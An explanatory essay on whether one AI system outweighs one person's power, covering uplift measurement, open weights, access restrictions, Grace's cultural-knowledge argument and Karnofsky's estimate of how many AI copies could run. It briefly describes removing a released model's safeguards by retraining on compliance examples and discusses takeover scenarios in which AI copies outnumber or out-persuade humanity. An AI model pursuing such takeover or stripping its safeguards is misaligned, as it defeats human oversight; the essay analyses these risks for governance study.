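# Whether one AI system is more powerful than one person alone, and what that means for restricting access to AI

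## What it means to compare an AI system, a person alone and a person with AI

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that regulate those companies, have to decide who may use the systems and for what. These decisions depend partly on estimates of power, meaning how much an AI system could bring about by itself, how much one person could bring about alone, and how much that person could bring about with the system's help. People disagree about restricting access to AI partly because their estimates differ and partly because "agency", "alone" and "uplift" each have more than one common meaning.

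### Agency and its four inputs

Agency here means the power to bring about intended results in the world, whether or not the agent is conscious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that a system's effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, and that none of this requires hostility or an inner life.

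Capability is a narrower notion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, that a machine-learning system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A structural engineer marooned on an island still has the capability to design a suspension bridge but has lost nearly all agency over suspension bridges. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, treating capability as potential whose results depend on organisations, infrastructure, markets and rules.

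*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) uses two vectors to describe what a person can do. The vector *x* lists the goods and resources they can access, and *c* lists personal characteristics, such as physical abilities, that let them turn those resources into things they actually do. The person's freedom is the set of everything they can achieve given both. An AI system that someone can buy is one more entry in *x*, and so is the knowledge of how to use it. The same system can therefore add a great deal to one person's agency and almost nothing to another's.

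Most entries in *x* come from other people. Social dependence is the need for other people's knowledge, labour, goods or permission to get something done. Building a small road bridge over a river, for example, requires all four.

Building a bridge requires knowing how far a steel beam can span under a given load and how the river's current will erode the foundations. Engineers learned much of this from bridges that fell down, and nobody could rediscover it in a lifetime. The bridge also takes the labour of surveyors, welders, a digger driver and a second person to hold the far end of a beam. The materials include steel, concrete, machines, fuel and the money to pay for them. Permission comes from the landowners on both banks, the planning office and the insurer. Neighbours and police officers also give tacit permission when they see a half-built bridge and leave it alone.

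These inputs can replace one another only in part. Money can buy labour and good design can save steel, but knowledge can't lift a beam. The scarcest input therefore tends to become the bottleneck, limiting the result however much the others improve. If the planning office takes two years to decide on an application, producing the drawings in a minute instead of three months brings the opening day forward by three months at most.

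### Two senses of "alone"

An isolated individual has no access to society's knowledge, goods or help. Such a person could, with luck and a sharp stone, fell a tree to bridge a stream. Even this example overstates how isolated a real person would be, because anyone who grew up among people remembers seeing a bridge.

A lone actor can use society's goods and tools but has no accomplices. Such a person can look up span tables, order timber, hire a small digger and build a footbridge across the same stream in a few weekends. Dozens of people help with this, but none of them shares the builder's purpose or needs to know it.

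The claim that one person alone can do very little is close to a truism about isolated individuals, but for lone actors it is an empirical claim, and it is false for some projects. Public worry about individual attackers concerns lone actors, so evidence about isolated individuals does little to calm it. The category of lone actors also has unclear boundaries. Kaufman (2023), a biosecurity worker, points out in *Public Weights?*, an essay on publishing AI models, that a person with expert advice could do part of a harmful project and dupe others into doing the rest. The people deceived are not accomplices, but they could still become suspicious, which accomplices usually would not.

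Placing an AI system in this scheme requires one more term, affordances, which are the options that a system or a person is given, such as network access, money, credentials, legal rights and employment. Gibson introduced the term in the psychology of perception for the actions that surroundings offer to a particular creature. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies the term to AI. A system may be able to write a persuasive email, but it can send one only if somebody has connected it to a mail server. The *Playbook* separates affordances from permissions, which are the actions a system has authority to take. For example, a system might have the technical access to read a social media site but no permission to post there. Here, "affordances" covers both. People get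 many of their affordances through law and custom, while an AI system starts with those its developers and users give it, although the *Playbook* also considers future systems that persuade people to give them more.

| | Knowledge | Labour | Materials | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated individual | Own memory | Own hands | Whatever lies nearby | Nobody to ask, nobody to refuse |
| Lone actor | Libraries, the internet, courses | Own hands, and hired help that does not know the purpose | Whatever shops and hire firms will supply | A resident's ordinary rights |
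| AI system without a user | Much of what people have written down | Work that a computer can do | Whatever its accounts and money reach | Whatever its operators grant |
| Lone actor with AI | The lone actor's sources, plus something that searches and explains them | The lone actor's labour, plus the system's work at a computer | Mostly the lone actor's | The lone actor's rights, within the provider's terms |

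AI adds most directly to the two left-hand columns. How much that matters depends on the bottleneck, which is different for a piece of software than for a bridge.

### What a force multiplier multiplies

"Force multiplier" is a military term. Citizendium's *Force multiplier* quotes the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who use it for a capability that significantly increases a force's combat potential and so the chance that its mission succeeds. Satellite navigation and stealth are standard examples. In civilian terms, a force multiplier is a tool that lets the same number of people achieve more. If one surveyor with a laser instrument does the work of five with tape measures, the factor is five.

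The Navalist, a site on naval affairs, complains that people now use "force multiplier" for anything that improves the odds, which would include extra troops. Properly used, the term implies that each unit does more of what it did before. The complaint is fair, and it applies to AI, which might also help a person do things they didn't do before.

Windows on Theory's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) proposes that language models could do for intelligence what forklifts do for muscle. Its author is far weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, but is stronger than she is when driving a forklift. If strength is measured by what gets lifted, it belongs to the driver and the forklift together. The comparison fits a chatbot, which responds to a user's prompts, better than an AI agent, which carries out a chain of steps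 with little or no supervision.

AI may have three separate effects on the person driving.

AI may make unskilled people more capable. For example, someone who has never designed anything could use it to produce a footbridge that stands up, so more people would be able to build footbridges.

AI may let the most skilled people do more without increasing the number of capable people. For example, an experienced engineer might take on a bridge span she would once have turned down.

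AI may also replace accomplices. One engineer with AI can produce the drawings, load calculations, purchase orders and correspondence for a bridge that used to take an office of six, even if the engineer is no more skilled than before. Any of the five colleagues no longer involved might have caught a mistake, asked who the bridge was for, or called the authorities.

Evidence about one effect is poor evidence about another. In 2023 a reader replying to Kaufman's essay argued that an expert would still have to weed out the falsehoods in a model's answers, and that such an expert could manage without the model. On that view, AI saved experts some time but was no use to people without their skills. Kaufman guessed that models were already useful for pulling scattered information together. Both were discussing the models of that year, and neither view is much evidence about whether AI can do the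 work of a team.

The comparison is the same whatever the purpose of the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats an AI capability as neutral in value until somebody's intentions and actions make it risky. For example, knowledge of what holds a bridge up can be used to build one or to bring one down.

### Uplift

Uplift is the measured gain in what a person can do with AI over what they can do with other available tools. If the comparison were with a person who had no tools, the measured gain would include everything that a search engine already provides.

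Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a minimum design with three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the AI system working by itself, and people working with the AI system. They define the uplift ratio as

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

In an invented example, twenty untrained people each design a footbridge. Four of the designs are safe when the people use ordinary tools and twelve are safe when they use AI, so *U* is 3. The system alone produces ten safe designs in twenty attempts. The synergy ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues call it, is the joint score of twelve divided by the better of the two separate scores, which are four for the people and ten for the system. Here it is 1.2. If the system alone had produced twelve safe designs, the ratio would be 1, and the people would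 have added nothing to its result.

If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the denominator is zero and *U* is infinite. The proposal treats this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. Small trials call for some caution, because a group of twenty with a true success rate of one in ten would still have no successes about one time in eight.

The ratio also doesn't show the starting point. A novice who goes from 1 success in 100 attempts to 5 has a *U* of 5. An expert who goes from 80 successes to 96 has a *U* of 1.2, although her failures have fallen from 20 to 4. Where a single success could do great harm, the expert's improvement may be more worrying despite its smaller ratio.

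Organisations mean different things by "uplift". According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute uses it for help to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. The developer Anthropic has a similar focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI, when it uses the term, means the change from one version of a model to the next. Figures from these four organisations therefore cannot be compared directly.

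Researchers also disagree on how much proof to require. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, at the customary significance threshold of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a much stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, and calculates that a trial with 30 people in each group has less than a 20% chance of detecting a moderate effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* drops formal testing after a trial run with volunteers and recommends describing how AI changes what people do. Whichever standard is right, a small trial that finds no significant uplift does not show that there is none.

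### Open weights and the forms of access restriction

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model, or release them for download, which makes the model "open weights". After releasing them, the developer can't withdraw the model or control its use.

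Safeguards hold up poorly once a model is published. Kaufman explains that developers mostly prevent harmful answers by training a model on many examples of refusal, and that further training on examples of compliance undoes this. His colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio cheaply removed the safeguards from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released, in this way. A developer can restrict or modify a private model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall a published one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the general point that such models are outside central control by design.

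An access restriction is any rule that limits who may use an AI system, for what, or how much. Laws can impose such rules and companies can adopt them unprompted. Roughly from mildest to most severe:

- The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or adds filters that block them.
- The provider caps how much one user may do, by number of requests, computing time or spending.
- The provider removes affordances, for instance by cutting the model off from the web or stopping it from running code.
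- The provider checks who its users are and turns some of them away.
- The provider gives the public a limited version and reserves the full one for vetted organisations.
- The developer keeps the weights closed, so that outsiders can reach the model only through a service.
- The developer withholds the model from everyone outside the company.

A refusal treats everyone who sends the same request alike, whether they are a bridge engineer or a saboteur. An identity check can let the engineer through, but she gives up some privacy. Every restriction listed above closed weights depends on the weights staying closed, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model, connect it to the web and run it without limit. If a company withholds a model from the public, questions about access remain inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models kept for internal use, asks which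 employees may use such a system, for which purposes and with which affordances, and notes that generous affordances could give a company large competitive advantages.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) says that closed models face increasing restrictions while the United States falls behind on open weights, and that both trends are bad for a decentralised future.

### The puzzle

Societies already restrain individuals through means such as police, courts, licences, locks and the need for other people's cooperation. If an AI system is effectively one more individual, those checks may be enough. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human power comes mainly from society and little from individual intelligence, which leads roughly to this conclusion. The system's operators would decide what it may access, much as an employer does with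 a new recruit.

If AI multiplies what one person can do, the same checks may fail. They work partly because catastrophic projects have tended to need many people, and because the few people who want catastrophe have mostly lacked the skill or the helpers. The number of attacks to expect depends on how many people have both the will and the means. In 2023, a reader of Kaufman's essay wrote on a discussion forum that people worried about catastrophe from AI had spent too much time on machines achieving agency and too little on machines increasing the agency of individual humans.

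The remark is about which danger gets attention. It does not show that machines acting by themselves are safe, and a strong argument that one danger is serious does not change how serious the other is. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two because human misuse can do severe harm through a system with little autonomy, and may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. The two dangers also need different remedies. Checking users' identities does not stop a system from acting against its operators' wishes, and disconnecting a system from the network does little to prevent misuse by a person who only wants its advice.

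## The case that one AI system would have little more power than one person alone

In an August 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that any one person's intelligence explains little of what people can do, so a machine that surpasses one person does not necessarily match the power of people in general. She accepts that intelligence helps, but disputes the claim that humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent. Introductions to the risks of AI often start from that claim and conclude that a more intelligent machine would dominate humans.

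### Grace's argument

Her first premise is that people are powerful because they share discoveries and accumulate them over time. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and the people who lived between them. Bob also lives among people who coordinate better. Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks, instant messaging and the internet.

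Alice and Bob live in different societies, so comparing them doesn't show how much intelligence helps within one society. Grace thinks it helps fairly little there too, since geniuses today live roughly like other people today. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and says that Mensa, a club for people with high IQ scores, isn't a major force in the world.

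This is a weaker part of the case. Income measures what employers will pay, which is a poor guide to what someone could bring about if they tried. People may also be too alike for the differences between them to show what a much larger difference would do. Grace anticipates this objection and answers it with chess ratings. The best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart, while guesses at the gap between random moves and amateur play run from 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is wide compared with the gap below it. A reader replied that the gap between chess players has more to do with practice than with general intelligence, in which case it is weak evidence on the question.

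Grace concludes from these premises that an AI system with human-level intelligence and nothing else should do little better than Alice. Such intelligence alone produces, in her words, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

She then considers a system twice as clever as any person, with full access to society. People get most of what they have by trading their labour for a small share of what everyone has produced. Someone twice as clever might earn more and buy more, but they would buy the same phones and medicines as everyone else. Their technology would not be twice as good, because one person contributes almost nothing to technology, and doubling that contribution would still add very little.

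Grace illustrates the difference in scale with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and, by her figures, took a hundred thousand people several years. It took that long even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician with an almost mythical reputation for cleverness. Grace allows that the project might have taken twice as many person-years without certain individuals, though she suspects that these were mostly people who ran things. She says that anyone who expects a system somewhat smarter than a person to outdo such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

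Most of the project's hundred thousand people built and ran factories and did no physics, so the number reflects the amount of other work the bomb required more than the amount of thinking. This supports Grace's conclusion, because a cleverer physicist would still have had to wait for the factories, but it makes the project a poor measure of how many minds one AI system could replace.

The reasoning also treats a society's achievements as a sum. If 100,000 people contribute equally to a project and one of them becomes twice as productive, the total rises by a thousandth of one per cent. But other achievements depend on the best single contribution, as Grace acknowledges in a footnote about mathematics. Suppose several people can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, even by working together. The first AI system to solve one is then only slightly better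 than the best human, yet it has surpassed everybody together. The power of one very clever system therefore depends on how many important problems depend on the best single contribution rather than on the sum of many.

Her remaining premise concerns affordances. What Bob can do depends heavily on whether he has a job, whether people listen to him, and whether he is a citizen or the president. Humans may give AI systems few of these advantages. A system without legal rights would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. If its owners keep the money it earns, it doesn't grow richer by working. People also have reason to distrust a system whose values they can't verify, and may prefer to give the job to a person with simpler tools. Grace also doesn't expect a moderately superhuman system to build up a private stock of technology, just as households today don't, because selling its work is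 so much easier.

She expects that systems of around human ability will not destroy the world immediately or amass power as easily as people imagine, but she still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

### Explorers who starved where other people lived

In a note, Grace says she has not read *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which she takes to be the standard reference for her first premise. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich had already set out much of the evidence in *The cultural niche* (2011). They argue that no human is nearly clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

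They ask the reader to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region wore five layers of footwear and sewed with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They had no trees for firewood, so they carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat with a wick of moss. They also had no springy wood, so they made short bows from driftwood, horn and antler. These materials withstand squeezing better than stretching, so they lashed a web of sinew to the side that stretches. A newcomer would need to know all this and much more, including how to tell from the colour and texture of sea ice whether it will bear a person's weight.

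Sir John Franklin's expedition tested this by accident. It set out in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years, and ice trapped the ships at King William Island. The sailors had two years to learn to live there. They all died of starvation, scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning from their tinned food, though the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a millennium. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

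Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003) describes a similar failure in the Australian interior. In 1860 Robert Burke and three companions left their base camp with five camels, a horse and twelve weeks' food. They reached the north coast after eight weeks, ran short of food after about ten weeks and began to eat the animals. Only one of the four, John King, survived, because Aboriginal people took him in.

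Boyd and colleagues call such episodes natural experiments, which overstates how much they can show. Historians remember the expeditions that ended badly, and Franklin's crews were large and probably ill, while Amundsen had only a few men to feed. But the explorers in these cases had intelligence and companions, and Franklin's men also had books. They lacked particular knowledge that other people had, and they failed to learn it from them, which matters for Grace's argument.

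Even an intelligent person would find some of this knowledge hard to recognise as knowledge. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020) repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and needs long soaking and toasting to make it edible. A clever cook who cut out the apparently pointless steps would do worse than one who followed custom. The cook would notice nothing wrong at first, because the cyanide is harmful in amounts too small to taste and the illness would come much later.

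### Lost tools and the dispute over Tasmania

Whole communities can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in north-west Greenland. By custom, the community buried their possessions with them. For about forty years the survivors had no kayaks, fish spears or bows, though these would have been useful and people remembered that they had existed. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. Boyd and colleagues regard this as the best-documented case of its kind.

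Tasmania is more famous and more doubtful. On the usual account, its people's tools became simpler after the island lost contact with mainland Australia. Henrich proposed a mathematical explanation in 2004. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person available. Copies usually turn out worse than the original, by a typical amount $\alpha$, but results vary with a spread $\beta$, and occasionally a learner surpasses the teacher. With $N$ learners, average skill changes in each generation by

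$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\gamma + \ln N)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.58. A larger population has more chances of producing someone who surpasses the teacher, and everybody in the next generation then copies that person. Skill grows only if $N$ is greater than $e^{\alpha/\beta - \gamma}$. If $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, that means about 620 people, and if it is eight times $\beta$, about 1,670. Below the threshold the skill decays, although nobody has become any less intelligent.

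Henrich's model has held up better mathematically than historically. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tried more conservative assumptions about the spread of skill and about whom people copy, and found that the model largely survived, while a related model of early modern humans did not. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) then examined the archaeology in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Leiden University's summary of that work, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), describes the Tasmanian record as being at odds with the models' predictions. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports that Tasmanians did lose simple bone tools, but then made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes.

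Other evidence is mixed. The 2019 paper also reports an experiment in which successive participants made paper planes. The planes flew further over the generations when each participant could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four, possibly because several examples were too much to keep in mind. By contrast, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 small societies and found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many food-getting tools they had and 39% of the variation in how complex the tools were. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) simulated scattered camps and found that exchange between them could preserve complex culture even at low population densities.

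Grace's argument needs only the claim that one person could not reinvent what a society knows, not a law relating population size to tools. The critics of the Tasmanian story don't deny that claim. In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues say they never rejected the relevance of population size to cultural evolution, only its use in explaining the archaeological record. The argument would be only slightly weaker without the Tasmanian example.

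### Surroundings, tools and power

François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras, had made a similar argument in 2017. His essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* disputed the prediction that an AI system able to improve its own design would become more intelligent at an ever faster rate. In his summary of the essay, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, surroundings, other people and a culture. He says that people's surroundings, not their brains, currently limit what their intelligence achieves, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation.

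In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet grants that people can speed up any problem-solving process. But he doubts there will be an intelligence explosion, because no system exists in isolation. Improving one part makes another part the bottleneck, as planning permission was for the bridge.

Chollet's claim about surroundings is easy to overstate, because the brain must matter as well. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has a child's surroundings and still never learns to read. Surroundings may be the bottleneck among people because people's brains are so similar. A system with a very different mind might be limited by something else. Bottlenecks also slow progress, but they don't establish where it must stop.

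Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that "intelligence" is too imprecise a word to reason with, so they use "capability" and "power" instead. By power they mean roughly agency, and they attribute humanity's power more to tools than to raw intelligence. AI systems could therefore become very capable while people kept most of the power, particularly since people can use the same systems as tools. In the passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more of human work to consist of controlling AI.

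Grace makes a similar point about the standard of comparison. An AI system that makes art on its own initiative would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than an artist in late 2022 using that year's image generators. An advanced system should therefore be compared with a person who has the best available tools. This lowers the system's relative power without lowering the power of the person with the tools.

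### What changes when the system has access to society

Franklin's crews and Alice all lacked something that a society could have given them. Amundsen had no more innate ability than Franklin's officers, but within two winters the Netsilik had taught him skills that no individual could have invented. His case supports the claim that isolated minds are weak, but it also shows how quickly someone in contact with others can learn skills that took them centuries to develop.

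A present-day language model starts out with access to much of humanity's stock of knowledge, because its developers train it on a large part of what people have written. Grace's own best guess is that AI systems easily outdo people both at extracting information from that stock and at coordinating. They would then be "in an even better position to compete with humans" than the usual argument about individual intelligence suggests, and the mistake she identified might make little difference to the outcome.

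Her argument still partly holds where knowledge isn't written down. People pick up habits by copying one another, and a factory's owner benefits from the knowledge of the people who built it without having that knowledge. The Polar Inuit could describe a kayak but couldn't make one. A system that has only read about a craft may be in the same position. But this gap comes from a lack of practice, and Grace thinks AI systems could probably close it if people gave them the same opportunities to learn.

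The premise about affordances also survives, but it is a prediction about human decisions rather than a limit on the system. One reader replied to Grace that withholding affordances would require societies to stop AI systems from holding wealth, using people as their agents and swaying public opinion, and to enforce these rules worldwide against strong commercial interests. Grace herself imagines AI systems that have no property or votes but speak so persuasively that people are constantly at risk of willingly handing them power.

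Other critics deny that one mind adds so little. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, replied briefly on Twitter. He cited ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins inside living cells, as evidence that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". He seems to mean that machinery far beyond what engineers can build is physically possible, that engineers mainly lack the understanding to design it, and that a mind with that understanding could gain great power by thinking. Ribosomes do show that such machinery is possible, but they are weaker evidence that thought alone would lead to it, since evolution produced them through a vast amount of physical trial and error. Soares also has in mind a system far beyond human ability, whereas Grace's comparisons concern one somewhat beyond it, so they could both be right.

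Soares added that humans can't "stack" into superintelligent corporations. If he is right, a hundred thousand people do not amount to a mind a hundred thousand times as good as one person's, and a large workforce is a weaker rival than Grace's arithmetic suggests on problems that need a single deep insight. A commenter in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a discussion of her essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered AI research as an example and argued that most recent progress in the field came from a few basic insights by a small number of people. The commenter expected the owners of capable systems to use them to find more. On this view, AI research depends more on deep insight than on the number of people working on it, though the argument leaves out the chips and electricity that researchers need to make use of an insight.

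The evidence from cultural evolution may also apply less to minds unlike ours. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, a modelling paper from July 2026, finds that learning from others is most useful to agents of intermediate capacity. Agents with very little capacity give each other nothing reliable to copy, while those with a great deal hardly need to copy. The agents were simulated, and humans look at first like a counterexample, because they are highly capable yet learn most of their skills from others. Still, the result raises the possibility that dependence on other people is a feature of minds about as capable as ours.

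Another of Grace's readers, who was much more worried than she was, imagined a clever human who thought a thousand times faster and had no boredom, fatigue or moral scruples. The reader doubted that even this mind could rebuild modern technology within thirty years if it started in the Stone Age, because too much of the work is physical. That doubt did not extend to a mind that started from anything like the modern world. Grace and this reader therefore agree about Alice but disagree about what would happen if a far more powerful thinker lived where Bob does.

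That disagreement is partly about quantity, which Grace treats as an open empirical question. She writes that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. Where "one AI system" falls between these depends on how many copies are running and how fast they think, and comparing it with a single person leaves out both.

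## The case that an AI system is not like a lone individual

Grace's Stone Age genius, Alice, works alone with only her own memory and two hands. An AI system exactly as intelligent as Alice would start with much of what people have written down and could work faster than a person. Its operators could also copy it, and the copies could work together. These differences could make AI systems powerful even if individual intelligence explains as little of human power as Grace argues.

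### Knowledge, copies, speed and coordination

A model's knowledge is in its weights, so every copy has all of it from the start. A developer trains the model once, however many copies will run, whereas a hundred engineers must each be educated separately. Copies might also share what they learn later. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an estimate published by the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2025, suggests that millions of AI workers could pick up missing skills very quickly if they learned on the job and shared the results.

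The operator of a capable AI system can also add copies without delay if it has spare chips, whereas a country that wants more engineers than its schools are producing has to wait years for them.

The advantage in speed is harder to measure. A copy needs no sleep, so it can work three eight-hour shifts a day. Its pace within a shift depends on how much it has to write. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of about 30,000 tokens an hour, while GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A model that wrote ten times as fast as people think would therefore take from 20 minutes to more than three hours to finish such a task.

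Speed and numbers help with different kinds of work. Extra copies of an AI system can check many bridges at once, but it takes a faster system to speed up a single check in which each step depends on the one before. Neither helps much when something other than thinking holds up the work. In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Grace describes a possible future in which science becomes "lightning fast" only where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she gives medicine as an example of a field where it isn't.

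Whether many copies of a model amount to more than many separate workers depends on how well they coordinate. The copies share the same knowledge and habits, can exchange files as fast as a network allows, and have no rival careers to protect. But because they are similar, they can also make the same mistake at the same time, and they will not necessarily pursue a common goal.

### How many copies the chips could run

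In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an AI system could be run. He argued that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people, by outnumbering them and gathering more resources. Training a model takes a vast amount of computing power, far more than running one copy, so developers can run many copies on the same chips once training ends.

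Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing power it would take to create AI able to transform the economy. He assumed that training would take $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that one copy would need $10^{14}$ operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time:

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

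The owner could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and could research how to use chips more efficiently.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them look different now.

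Karnofsky imagined one system, arriving around 2036, that could do any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. Developers have instead released a series of systems that do some of this work very well and some of it badly. Each copy of these systems therefore counts as a worker only for particular tasks.

He also assumed a training run far larger than is possible today. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 could perform about $10^{25}$ operations a day. At that rate, $10^{30}$ operations would take more than 270 years.

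The computing needed to run a copy may have changed most. Karnofsky's figure of $10^{14}$ operations a second was a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate with the same training run would cut the number of copies to 30 million. Since then, developers have improved their models partly by letting them compute for longer on each question. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if this extra computing happens mainly when customers use a model, the first human-level systems will have less immediate impact. Forethought's version of the essay starts from an estimate of "millions" of copies that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in 2024. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, the same chips could run only 3 million copies instead of Karnofsky's 300 million. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also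 predicts fewer simultaneous copies if developers rely on this extra computing.

Ord's argument is mainly about the first months after a breakthrough. It gives less reassurance about the years that follow, because AI prices are falling. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A system too expensive to run in large numbers when it first appears may therefore be cheap a year or two later.

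The remaining assumption is that the owner can use all the training chips to run copies. A developer that rented its chips would have to pay for them again, and a developer with customers would have to stop serving those customers or find more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was already using about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025.

Epoch AI more recently estimated how many workers OpenAI's existing chips could replace on tasks that AI can already do, without assuming a future training run. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one worker.

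| Source | Chips | What counts as one worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Those for a future training run | $10^{14}$ operations a second | 300 million for a year |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's for running models in 2025 | $10^{15}$ operations a second, an estimate for the human brain | About 100,000 |
| Epoch AI | The same | The tokens a person thinks in a working day | About 80 million |
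| Epoch AI | The same | The tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's software tasks | 2.4 million to 24 million |

Epoch AI combines the last two methods into a median estimate of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only about 1% or less of the world's workers, so it would not transform the economy by its size alone. The effect would depend on what work OpenAI assigned them. The leading AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people, so 7 million capable workers assigned to AI research would outnumber them by about 700 to one.

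Karnofsky's figure was therefore a poor prediction of how many copies a company could run in the mid-2020s, but even a hundredth of it would be far too many copies to compare with one person. However, his conclusion about defeating humanity also assumes that the systems coordinate with one another against people, and he postpones the question of why they would.

### A glut of labour and a crowd of new agents

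Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, an essay from April, separates two changes that Karnofsky's count runs together.

One change from AI is a glut of cognitive labour, meaning useful thinking of every kind. Until recently nearly all of it came from human brains, which made it expensive and slow to expand. Grace compares the change to the shift from gathering wild plants to growing them. It also affects who controls the supply. Everyone is born with one brain's worth of thinking. The head of a large company may indirectly control a million times as much, but employees keep some of theirs to follow politics, bargain and look after their own interests. Grace expects it to become harder for them to do this if other parties can direct far larger amounts of thinking against them.

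The other change is the arrival of what she calls "new guys", meaning agents that have goals and act on them. A calculator does cognitive labour but is not a guy in this sense. So far, people have been the only guys with enough cognitive labour to matter strategically, and their numbers grow slowly. Companies are now trying to turn AI models into agents because an agent is worth more than a tool that somebody has to operate. The companies can start new agents almost at will, and nobody knows these agents' values well.

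Grace thinks that probably none of these changes would threaten human extinction by itself, and that plentiful cognitive labour alone would be very good. She worries that the new agents will end up controlling most of the new labour. This fits her 2022 essay, where she said that a system would need to be the size of a society to achieve what a society achieves. She now describes how companies might build something of that size.

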